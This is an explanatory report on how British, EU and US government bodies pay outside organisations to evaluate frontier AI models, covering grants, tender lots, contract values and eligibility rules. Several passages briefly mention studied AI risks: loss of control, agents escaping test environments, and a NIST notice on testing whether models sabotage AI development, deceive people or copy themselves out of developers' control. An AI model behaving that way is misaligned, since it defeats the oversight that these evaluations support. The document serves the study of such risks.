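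The Challenge Fund is a £5 million programme, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Researchers at universities, research bodies and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply, but companies could not. However, the notice on Contracts Finder (2025) marks the fund as suitable for small and medium-sized businesses and unsuitable for voluntary organisations and social enterprises.

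When the fund opened on 5 March 2025, DSIT (2025) promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. Three months later, the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reported more than a hundred applications but named no winners. There still seems to be no public list of awards. The budget would cover 25 grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum, and some of the grants may well have gone to evaluators. The lack of a list is the largest gap in what is known about evaluators' income from AISI's grants, because this fund's stated purpose is the closest to their work.

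### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million to fund research into building AI systems that do what people intend and remain under human control. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their proposals, and awarded grants to 60.

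The average grant is £450,000 if the whole £27 million goes to these 60 projects, which is more than twice the largest grant from either of the other programmes. Official accounts differ on whether it does. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the £27 million as "available" for research, while the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page describes it as already awarded. Recipients can also get computing credits, and neither account separates these from cash.

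The project mainly funds work to make AI safer, with testing in a supporting role. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute asks for "mitigations", meaning ways to reduce the risks from AI systems that act against people's intentions. Researchers might find ways to stop dangerous actions that a system attempts, or design systems that don't attempt them. But ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* also lists the design of benchmarks and evaluations among the priorities, along with subjects such as cryptography and cognitive science.

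AISI chose three projects to show the range of the work. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio is also one of the seven expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus, though a selection board makes the funding decisions. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method with more predictable results. None of the three projects is mainly about testing existing models.

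One of the Canadian projects is closer to evaluation. Bei Jiang, a researcher at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), is developing ways to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch (Amii, 2026). Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of catching it, but if the model had a million conversations a day, it would give dangerous advice about ten times a day. Jiang is borrowing statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events. Another Amii researcher, Linglong Kong, is working on mitigation, studying how to correct models that pick up bad behaviour after release.

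In February 2026, the government said a second round would open that summer. AISI has since closed applications and says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run more academic grant programmes. An evaluator that missed the first round therefore can't count on another chance soon, and a company may not be eligible for the academic programmes.

### Who else pays into the Alignment Project

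The British government shares the cost with more than a dozen other backers, including public bodies in Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and venture capital investors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, with Amazon Web Services providing computing. All four companies or their parent groups develop AI models.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, that the money pays for more of the projects that had already passed review and does not influence the selection. The official announcements do not break down the other £21.4 million, so the British government's share is unclear.

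Researchers apply through DSIT's website, but the funders do not simply pool their money for AISI to spend. Each can score the applications by its own criteria. DSIT has a standard grant agreement for the projects it pays for, and other funders may use their own, so the terms can differ considerably. In the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI recommends projects lasting 4 to 6 months when it funds them directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme in general.

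Canada, for example, contributes through a research programme run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is paying for four projects by Canadian researchers, including the two at Amii. Each Amii project receives $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year, with an option to extend for another. OpenAI gave its grant with administrative help from Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that is also one of the backers.

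A project can therefore be among the 60 without receiving any British public money. Counting the full £27 million would overstate what evaluators earn from governments, and an accurate total would require knowing who pays for each project.

### Why commercial testers get few grants

DSIT's standard agreement for the Alignment Project makes it a "fundamental condition" that the funded work is not an economic activity, which in subsidy law broadly means offering goods or services on a market. A university doing basic research without selling anything would normally meet the condition, but a firm building a test to sell to AI developers would not.

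The condition exists because of the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which limits the help public bodies can give businesses. If DSIT gave one testing firm money to develop a product, the firm could undercut competitors that had to pay their own costs. A contract at a market price does not raise this problem, because the supplier gets no special advantage. This helps explain why companies such as Gray Swan and Pattern Labs appear among AISI's contractors but not on its published list of Systemic AI Safety Grants.

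The condition applies to the funded work, so a company that sells tests could in principle accept a grant for research it does not sell, but it would have to ensure that the grant did not subsidise the rest of its business. AISI also told applicants that an organisation classed as an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain small public subsidies over three financial years. Two grants of £200,000 each, if both counted as such subsidies, would put a company over that limit.

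The same rules can apply to non-profits, because what an organisation does matters as well as its legal form. For example, AISI says a research body that sells AI models may count as an enterprise. If a non-profit with DSIT contracts, such as Rethink Priorities, took an Alignment Project grant from the department, it would probably have to keep the money separate from its contract work.

The Alignment Project offers companies venture capital as an alternative to a grant. An investor gives the company money in exchange for part ownership. This could suit a start-up with software it can sell to many customers. It is less useful to a small firm that sells its experts' time, because such a firm usually grows only by hiring, so investors may see little chance of a large return.

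Subsidy law allows the government to fund companies. Businesses could apply for the Systemic AI Safety Grants, and Newton's Tree won one. In 2026 Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, went further with *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, a £4.5 million competition for AI benchmarks in healthcare and advanced materials. A business or a research and technology organisation had to lead each project, and universities could only be partners. The agency used an existing subsidy scheme that allows grants for commercial research.

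Companies that take this route have to pay part of the project's costs themselves. Innovate UK covers up to 70% of a small firm's eligible costs and up to 50% of a large firm's, while the Alignment Project covers all eligible costs. A small firm that did all the work on a £500,000 benchmark project would have to contribute at least £150,000, although the competition's rules don't allow any partner to account for more than 70% of the costs. AISI could use a similar scheme to fund commercial tests of dangerous capabilities, but firms would need other income to cover their share.

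## Who won the EU AI Office's tender, and what must they deliver?

The AI Office's main purchase from outside evaluators is a tender with a budget of €9.08 million, which the Commission divided into six lots. At least two of the resulting contracts run for about three years. FAR.AI, an American non-profit, leads a group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp are working on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and the consultancy Technopolis Group is working on harms to society. The lead contractors for the other three lots are not known. The prices in the winning bids are not known either, so the amounts below are budgets.

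### The lots and their budgets

The Commission announced the tender in May 2025, as MLex reported in *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), and opened it to bids on 10 July. Werner (2025) reports in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that bids were due by 25 August and that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Bidders had just over six weeks to find partners and write a bid.

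| Lot | Subject | Budget | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Unknown |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead unknown |
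| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics at Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unknown |

The six budgets add up to the total that the Future of Life Institute reported. A Romanian tender site gives a higher estimate, €9.33 million, for the July call (licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025)). The Commission may have added €250,000 between the announcement and the call, but that site is the only source for the higher figure.

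Three-quarters of the money is for the first four lots. These cover the four risks that signatories must assess under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The Commission named the same four risks when it began enforcing the Act's rules in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The sociotechnical lot covers broader harms that build up as millions of people use a model, such as discrimination and threats to free speech or public health.

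Cyber offence has the largest budget, although the AI Office already has expertise in it. Most of the staff in its safety unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The budget may be large because the tests are expensive. SpecOps's simulated company network cost DSIT about €1.2 million, well over half the value of the AI Office's cyber lot.

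British spending is generally larger. DSIT's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, signed nine days before the EU call opened, is worth nearly three times as much as the cyber lot. But the EU contracts are longer. Most of AISI's contracts lasted a year or less, while FAR.AI's group can plan its staffing for three years.

### Why the Commission needs the work

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, cites three articles of the AI Act as the basis for the tender. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether developers comply, and Article 92 lets it evaluate their models. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict a model's availability.

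These powers build on each other. Suppose the AI Office's monitoring shows that a new model is unusually good at planning biological experiments. The Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, and if the results give rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can demand better safeguards under Article 93. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

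The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. A test that an outside evaluator wrote in 2026 could therefore become evidence in court, where the developer's lawyers would look for flaws in it. AISI's contractors face less of this pressure because its testing is voluntary. The EU contractors have no enforcement powers. They supply tests, methods and advice, and the Commission decides what to do with the results.

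The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* reports that the Commission awarded the loss-of-control contracts late in 2025, and Technopolis held its first project meeting in January 2026. That left the contractors only about seven months before enforcement began.

### From workshops to tests

The five risk lots involve much the same tasks, though the amount of each varies. The contractors start by holding workshops with the AI Office, which are supposed to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. A scenario describes one way the harm could happen, including who causes it and what skills and equipment they have. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the AI Office should become concerned.

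An invented example shows how these fit together. Experts at a workshop divide a biological attack into three stages. They estimate that a person without training would succeed at the first stage 50% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%. The chance of completing all three is 1% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). An AI model that raises success at the first stage from 50% to 60% increases the overall chance to only 1.2%. A model that raises success at the second stage from 20% to 60% triples it to 3%. If the experts think current models are most likely to help at the second stage, the contractors should put most of their effort into testing that stage.

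The threshold depends on how much added risk the AI Office will accept. If the Office decides to act when a model doubles the overall chance, the threshold for the second stage is a 40% success rate, assuming the model does not help with the other two stages.

The estimates are the weak point, because nobody has good data on how often untrained people succeed at making biological weapons. Experts have to guess, and they may disagree by a factor of ten. A threshold defined as a doubling of the risk is less sensitive to these errors than one defined as a fixed probability, because an error in the estimate for, say, the third stage cancels out. But the AI Office would still have to decide whether doubling a tiny risk is worth acting on.

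The contractors then develop new tests, which remain private to the Commission. These tests have to be connected to the thresholds, which requires finding out what a score means in practice. For example, a model that answers 70% of a set of biology questions correctly does not necessarily help 70% of novices complete a laboratory task.

SecureBio, an American non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, will do part of that job. According to SecureBio (2026), it will write custom tests for threats that existing tests don't cover, check the quality of tests, and compare models' scores with those of human experts. It will also build software to make biological testing quicker and more consistent.

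### Using tests that already exist

The Commission also wants the contractors to bring existing public tests into the new framework. For biology, these include SecureBio's own Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve practical problems in virology laboratories. An existing test costs less than a new one and lets the AI Office compare a new model's score with those of earlier models. But developers may know the questions or have trained their models on similar ones.

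The contractors have to work out which part of the risk model each test measures. In the invented example, the AI Office would learn little about the second stage from a public test that covers only the first, however hard its questions were. If several tests measure the same stage, an AI model that does well on all of them is not necessarily several times as worrying.

SecureBio is in a slightly awkward position because it helps decide how to test for biological risks while supplying a test of its own. This arrangement may well be the best available, since few organisations have the expertise, but the AI Office needs staff who can judge SecureBio's test against the alternatives.

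### A standard way to assess risk

The contractors must also write a reference procedure for assessing risk with these tests, and a template for reporting the results. These matter because the details of a test can change its result. For example, a model that completes a task in 30% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). With a threshold of 40%, the model would seem safe enough if the tester allows one attempt, but not if the tester allows five and counts one success as a pass.

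A good procedure would therefore fix the number of attempts, the tools the model can use, the computing budget and the scoring method. It would also explain how to check whether the tester got the best possible performance out of the model. The template should require testers to record all of this, so that another evaluator can repeat the work and the Commission can defend it.

The right settings depend on the scenario. An attacker who can check whether an answer works can try five times, but someone handling a dangerous pathogen may get only one chance. A single procedure for all five risks would probably miss such differences, which is one reason for each group of contractors to write its own.

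### Red teaming and uplift studies on request

The Commission can ask the contractors for more complex evaluations, including red teaming and uplift studies. These are expensive, partly because uplift studies can need many participants. In the invented example, a study would need about 80 people with access to the model and 80 without it to tell reliably whether the model raises success at the second stage from 20% to 40%. (This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% limit on false alarms.) Detecting a smaller improvement, from 20% to 30%, would require nearly 300 people in each group.

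If the task takes place in a laboratory, the contractor also has to pay for space, materials and supervision. AISI's laboratory uplift study cost about €245,000. One study at that price each year would use about 40% of the CBRN lot's budget, which also has to cover the workshops, tests and briefings. The AI Office can probably afford only a few large studies and will have to save them for the models it is most worried about.

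Red teaming is cheaper to start but quickly goes out of date, because developers change their safeguards with each release. FAR.AI will do this work in two lots. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists red teaming among the consortium's CBRN tasks and lists FAR.AI as a subcontractor for red teaming in the harmful manipulation lot.

### Briefings

The last task is to brief the AI Office regularly on new models, new sources of risk, ways of getting better performance out of models, safeguards and incidents. The briefings add to the office's own monitoring. They also help when the tasks in a long contract become outdated. The Commission wrote its list of tasks in 2025 and the work continues until the end of 2028, by which time today's tests may be far too easy. If a briefing shows that this has happened, the AI Office has a reason to order different work.

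### Differences between the lots

The loss-of-control contractors have an especially hard job, because loss of control has never happened on the scale that worries the Commission. The Commission warns in procurement records cited by The Irish Times that it "may result in large-scale safety or security threats". The contractors are building tools to help officials judge how the risk changes as models improve. METR describes its task as supporting the AI Office's "approach and technical methods" for assessing the risk, which suggests it spends at least part of its time on methods rather than on testing particular models.

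Technopolis's task is broader and less tied to dangerous capabilities. In *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), Technopolis Group promises risk models and evaluations designed for enforcing the AI Act. It will also design a "technical compliance toolkit", report regularly on risks and carry out further evaluations when the AI Office asks. Thresholds will probably be harder to set here. People can agree that a model should not help anyone make a nerve agent, but they agree much less on how much political bias in a chatbot is too much.

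The contractor for the sixth lot, which isn't tied to a particular risk, supplies software for running tests on AI agents, help with cloud computing, and a method for evaluating models on many kinds of benchmark. An agent may have to browse websites, write code or operate a computer for hours, so the software must provide a realistic environment, record everything the agent does and stop the agent from escaping it.

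The Commission ordered this software in the same tender as the tests that may have to run on it, so the AI Office's contractors will have to agree on a common format early or spend time converting tests later. AISI already had its Inspect software when it bought simulated networks, so it could require suppliers to build for Inspect. The AI Office did have some testing experience. In July 2025, it was one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes to run cybersecurity tests on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

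### Who the winners are

At least 13 organisations, along with academics at two universities, are working on the three lots whose main contractors are known. The organisations include specialist evaluators, research groups and a traditional consultancy.

FAR.AI's group divides the work by expertise. FAR.AI was founded in 2022 and does research on AI safety and red teaming. SecureBio covers biological threats. SaferAI, the French non-profit that reviewed AISI's risk methods, works on risk modelling. The three subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and EquiStamp for engineering the tests. GovAI, a research organisation based in Britain, set up a threat modelling team in 2025, according to its annual report for that year.

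Organisations that bid jointly for a Commission contract normally share responsibility for all of it, so if one partner fails to deliver, the Commission can turn to the others. A subcontractor takes on less risk but depends on the main contractor for its work and pay. A small non-profit with few reserves may prefer to be a subcontractor.

EquiStamp, an American company that tests models for weaknesses, appears in both the CBRN and the loss-of-control lots. The loss-of-control lot also includes METR, a non-profit that assesses models with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI. The Irish Times does not identify the lead contractor or report whether the three bid together.

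Technopolis is a policy consultancy rather than a specialist in testing models. Technopolis Group notes in its announcement that it had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. That experience probably helped it write a convincing bid. Its partners supply much of the technical knowledge. TNO is a large Dutch institute for applied research, Algorithm Audit is a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias, and WIK-Consult is a German consultancy specialising in communications and digital markets.

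### How non-EU organisations could take part

FAR.AI, SecureBio, METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI are all American. None of them explains in its announcement how it met the Commission's nationality rules. They probably qualified under the EU's Financial Regulation, which opens Commission tenders to bidders from countries that have signed the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, where that agreement applies. The United States and the United Kingdom are both members.

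The agreement covers many consultancy services but mostly excludes research and development. The Commission classified this tender as "evaluation consultancy services", which probably made it easier for American organisations to bid. A foreign organisation can also bid through a European subsidiary, or join as a subcontractor, since the Commission does not normally apply its nationality rules to subcontractors. These routes would have suited GovAI and EquiStamp in the CBRN lot, but FAR.AI leads that group and so needed to qualify as a bidder.

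The Digital Europe Programme, which funds the tender, lets the Commission exclude foreign-controlled organisations from some sensitive projects. The Commission evidently did not use this power to exclude all American evaluators, even though the work includes private tests of dangerous capabilities. It may have had little choice if it wanted experienced suppliers.

Besides meeting nationality rules, Commission bidders usually have to prove that they have done similar work before and have enough staff and money to finish the job. An evaluator with ten employees would struggle to prove this alone, which helps explain why FAR.AI's bid brought together six organisations.

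### How much each organisation might earn

If FAR.AI's group received the full €1.8 million over three years and split it evenly, each of the six organisations would get €100,000 a year, less than the £145,000 that AISI pays some of its staff. The whole group's €600,000 a year would cover three or four people at that salary, before any other costs.

The real split is unlikely to be even. FAR.AI has to manage the project and deal with the Commission as well as do research, while a subcontractor may be needed for only a few workshops. In one plausible but invented split, FAR.AI would receive 40% of the money (€240,000 a year), SecureBio and SaferAI 20% each (€120,000), and the three subcontractors would share the remaining 20% (€40,000 each).

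The income would also vary from year to year. The workshops and new tests come early, so the organisations responsible for them may earn most of their money in 2026 and 2027. Income from red teaming and uplift studies depends on what the AI Office orders, and much of the money for an uplift study goes to participants and laboratories, not to the evaluator's own staff. The group may also have bid below the budget to win, in which case all these amounts are too high.

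METR calls the contract "a small part of our income". METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, estimates that each of its three main programmes could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The whole loss-of-control lot, which METR shares with at least two others, is worth roughly $700,000 a year if it lasts three years.

The lot budgets are not a reliable measure of evaluators' income from the EU. The lots for CBRN, loss of control and sociotechnical risks total €4.8 million, but a good part of the sociotechnical money goes to consultancies and research institutes that do many other things. EquiStamp and FAR.AI each earn money from two lots. The other three lots are worth €4.28 million, almost half the tender, and apart from FAR.AI's subcontract it is not known how much of that goes to specialist evaluators.

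### A research grant for similar work

The EU also funds research on testing general-purpose AI through Horizon Europe, its main research programme. CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* sets out a call for proposals that covers some of the same risks as the tender, including CBRN hazards and cybersecurity. Applicants could propose ways to predict new capabilities, to assess capabilities that are economically important or open to misuse, or to study what happens inside a model when a new capability emerges.

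The money comes as grants, and each project must produce example benchmarks and share them with AI developers and policymakers. The tests that evaluators build under the tender, by contrast, stay with the Commission. Researchers can keep results out of the public domain if they have a good reason, but they must then explain how developers and policymakers will get access. The grants are therefore a poor way to pay for secret tests of dangerous capabilities, but they suit work on methods, which remains useful once it is public.

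The grants also require a good deal of extra work. Projects must involve experts from the social sciences and humanities, take part in international evaluation contests, measure their own progress, share results on a European AI platform and coordinate with other EU projects. A university with a research office can manage this more easily than a small evaluator. However, Horizon Europe normally covers all direct costs for this type of project and adds 25% for overheads, so a team that spends €100,000 on research could receive up to €125,000.

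Horizon Europe grants have stricter nationality rules than the tender. A project normally needs at least three organisations from different countries that belong to the EU or are associated with the programme. Britain is associated, so GovAI could receive a grant. American organisations such as FAR.AI and METR can usually join a project but must cover their own costs. It is unclear whether any specialist evaluator has won money from the call.

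## How does the US centre pay outside evaluators?

CAISI buys far less outside evaluation than AISI does. Only two of its orders for tests of AI models are known, both from autumn 2025. SecureBio won one for biology, and Analygence, a Maryland contractor, won the other for hacking tasks. The two orders are worth up to $2.4 million (£1.8 million) in total, compared with about £24 million of British contracts. Most organisations that work with CAISI get no money from it.

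### Biology and chemistry

On 14 August 2025, NIST signed agreements with five suppliers to develop tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) names them as SecureBio, Signature Science, Deloitte, the research contractor Battelle, and Frontier Design Group of Virginia. Signature Science and Deloitte's British firm had already built similar tests for AISI.

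These are basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future purchases. Under US procurement rules they are not contracts, and NIST owes a supplier nothing until it places an order. A supplier can therefore announce that CAISI has selected it without ever receiving any income from the agreement.

The competition opened in April 2025, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST warned bidders that it did not yet have the approvals it needed under the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. Without them, NIST could cancel the competition and would not reimburse bidders for their costs. The government renamed the institute in June, while bidding was still open, but the competition went ahead.

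SecureBio received its first order, for $331,800 (about £250,000), on 17 October 2025. That is close to the median of AISI's direct awards in early 2024. The figure comes from Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a commercial copy of federal records, and does not appear in NIST's award notice or SecureBio's announcement. The order was SecureBio's only one as of December 2025. The tests are not public, but SecureBio describes the American award as a contract for biological evaluations. It counts the award as the first of its two major government contracts, the other being its share of the EU tender.

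The most that NIST can spend is less clear. NIST gives a "total agreement ceiling value" of $3 million, while Federal Compass lists a $3 million ceiling for SecureBio alone. If each supplier had its own ceiling, the total would be $15 million. A shared ceiling is more likely, because NIST calls the $3 million a total and Signature Science (2025) also says CAISI places orders under a single $3 million limit.

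The agreements ran for one year, with options for four more. Spread over all five years, a shared $3 million would come to $600,000 a year, or $120,000 for each supplier, which is too little for an evaluator to build a team. The first year ended on 17 August 2026, and it is not clear whether NIST took up the first option.

### Hacking tasks

The Analygence order is larger. It pays for "evaluation tasks for assessing cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models" and is worth up to $2,095,338, according to HigherGov, another commercial site that copies federal records. By late 2025, NIST had committed $813,700 of that. The order ran from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026.

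The record lists NIST as the buyer and does not mention CAISI. But the order's internal reference, OU00-25-NEW-055, is close to the one for the biology agreements, OU00-25-NEW-053, so the same part of NIST probably requested both. Testing models for cyber risks is also one of CAISI's main jobs.

NIST pays Analygence by the hour. If a task takes longer to build than expected, NIST pays for the extra time, up to the order's maximum. Hourly pay is safer for the supplier than the fixed prices in many test-writing contracts, but the supplier can't make a large profit by finishing early.

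Few specialist evaluators could have competed for this work. NIST invited bids only from small businesses that already held places on its contract for cybersecurity and privacy support, and received two bids. US rules generally do not count a non-profit as a small business, so METR would have been ineligible. A non-profit could still have been a subcontractor to Analygence, but HigherGov lists none.

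### Notices without a known purchase

Some of CAISI's most interesting plans for buying evaluation have not gone beyond market research. US agencies often begin a purchase with a "sources sought" notice, in which they describe what they need and ask firms whether they could supply it. The agency pays nothing for the replies and may decide not to buy. These notices appear on the same government website as real contract opportunities, so they are easy to mistake for purchases.

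In March 2025, NIST (2025) looked for suppliers who could test how well models write software and do AI research. The work would have included tasks with human baselines, such as the time an expert needs for each task. NIST was also interested in whether a model could sabotage AI development, deceive people or copy itself out of the developer's control. METR specialises in similar work. Suppliers needed experience of evaluating frontier models and had ten days to reply in at most 15 pages. No contract seems to have followed.

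With its second notice, on 24 February 2026, NIST began looking for firms to host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can test a closed model through the developer's service, but someone has to supply the hardware to run an open one, and the largest models need a lot of it.

NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026, revised 10 March) would require the host to make new models available within a few business days of release and to handle sudden increases in use. The host would also have to check that it was running each model correctly, since a badly configured model can score lower than it should. All the equipment would have to be in the United States. The host could not keep any data from the tests, which would help CAISI keep its questions secret.

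NIST said the notice did not commit it to award a contract or even to hold a competition. It expected to ask for prices by the end of March and sign a contract by the end of June, but there is no public sign that it did either. CAISI has since assessed open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It may have run them on government computers or through an existing cloud contract.

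Even if NIST signed a hosting contract, the money would go to a cloud company, not an outside evaluator. The contract might still help evaluators indirectly, because a test is more useful to CAISI if CAISI can run it on every important model.

### How much of the $55 million is CAISI's

The $55 million that some accounts give as CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year almost certainly overstates the centre's budget. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, calls the whole sum the centre's operating budget, but then divides it into $10 million for CAISI and $45 million for NIST's wider research on AI and measurement. The article is on the website of a company that sells grant-writing software, and its split interprets the spending bill rather than quoting it, but the $10 million matches The New York Times's figure for CAISI.

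Cummings reports that CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. If NIST used both known orders in full and charged them to a single year, they would take up about a quarter of that year's $10 million. CAISI also has to pay its staff from this budget, which leaves little money for a contract like AISI's £5 million agreement with Rethink Priorities UK.

The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology, invested $10 million from July 2024 for NIST to build evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, and develop good practice. NIST has committed $6.2 million of it, according to the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. The $6.2 million may include staff and equipment as well as outside suppliers. The investment might also explain why IFP puts CAISI's operational budget at $15 million, since $10 million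 over two years would add $5 million a year.

NIST's other AI contracts are much larger than CAISI's. In December 2025, NIST announced two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting infrastructure from cyber attacks. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, operates both and calls this an expansion of its long collaboration with NIST (MITRE, 2025). Cummings puts their initial funding at $20 million. NIST also hired GBS Solutions to support its work on AI standards and risk management (OrangeSlices AI, *GBS beats out 19 to win NIST Artificial Intelligence Standards Development*).

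| Supplier | Work | Maximum value | Tests of frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological evaluations | $331,800 (first order) | Yes |
| Analygence | Hacking tasks | $2,095,338 | Yes |
| MITRE | AI for manufacturing and cybersecurity | $9,895,000 | No |
| GBS Solutions | AI standards and risk management, over four years | $7,255,284 | No |

NIST does not seem to have a cooperative agreement with any outside centre for testing frontier models. Such an agreement resembles a grant, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. NIST could have funded the MITRE centres this way, but the one matching payment in HigherGov's records is an order under a contract, which covers MITRE's costs and adds a fixed fee. The order is worth about half of the $20 million, so there may be another. The centres are meant to help industry adopt AI and defend its systems, and they are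 separate from CAISI.

CAISI also has no grant programme like those in Britain. Cummings describes a proposal by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, for NIST to spend $8 million to $15 million a year on about 20 research projects. That would cost about as much as CAISI's current budget.

### Working with CAISI for nothing

The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, which Congress amended in 1986 to allow CRADAs, bans federal laboratories from paying their CRADA partners. A laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds to non-Federal parties". The partner can pay the laboratory.

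CAISI signed its CRADA with OpenMined in March 2026. OpenMined makes free software that lets organisations run calculations on one another's data without handing the data over. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a plan to use this for AI evaluations when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential.

Evaluators often face this problem. Suppose a biology lab has written secret questions about dangerous pathogens, and an AI company has an unreleased model. If the lab sends over its questions, the company could train the model on them, but if the company sends over the model, someone could steal it. Ideally, the software would let the two sides run the test together without sharing their secrets, and see only the score. Both would still have to trust the software.

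OpenMined gets to try its methods with a government tester, and NIST plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards. If those standards recommended methods like OpenMined's, more organisations would have a reason to use its software, which could help OpenMined raise money elsewhere.

The NIST AI Consortium offers a much larger group a similar deal. NIST founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations, then renamed it in May 2026 and invited more to join. NIST now wants the consortium to promote AI innovation and adoption as well as measurement. New members offer expertise, products, data or models, and normally have to sign a CRADA. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals can't, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

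Two of the consortium's six groups are especially relevant to outside evaluators. One will identify gaps in the methods for testing AI. The other, which NIST is restarting, will share ways to measure chemical and biological risks. A member could learn which problems NIST cares about before it advertises a contract, and could persuade other members to adopt its own methods. The other groups work on draft standards, templates for documenting AI systems, risk labelling, and the weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis.

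Members bear the cost of the staff they lend. If a researcher costs an evaluator $200,000 a year in salary and overheads, lending that person for one day a week costs $40,000 a year. A large company can easily afford this, but a non-profit with ten staff may not be able to. Membership also has limited value as a credential, because NIST restricts what members can say about it and does not endorse their products.

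Outside scientists can also work with NIST as guest researchers, and anyone can comment on its drafts. NIST has announced that the centre is taking comments on a guide to uplift studies until 22 February 2027. An evaluator that runs these studies has a good reason to comment, because the final guide may influence what future customers ask for.

CAISI's agreements with other parts of the government bring outside evaluators even less income. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems on a shared platform called USAi. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI supplies measurement expertise, and the two bodies will write guidelines for testing systems before and after agencies adopt them. Outside evaluators might get paid work later if agencies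 hire them to test systems under these guidelines.

CAISI also leads a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which brings in experts from other agencies. These experts can do some of the work that AISI buys from contractors, particularly work involving classified information. CAISI's small spending on outside evaluators therefore does not mean the US government does little testing.

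### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for examining the most capable models before release. Under Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies must develop a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".

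The order should increase the government's need for tests, especially tests that are ready in advance. NIST took more than four months to sign agreements after opening its biology competition, and another two months to place its first order with SecureBio. An agency with 30 days to examine a model can't wait that long, so it needs finished tests or suppliers who have already agreed terms and can start at once.

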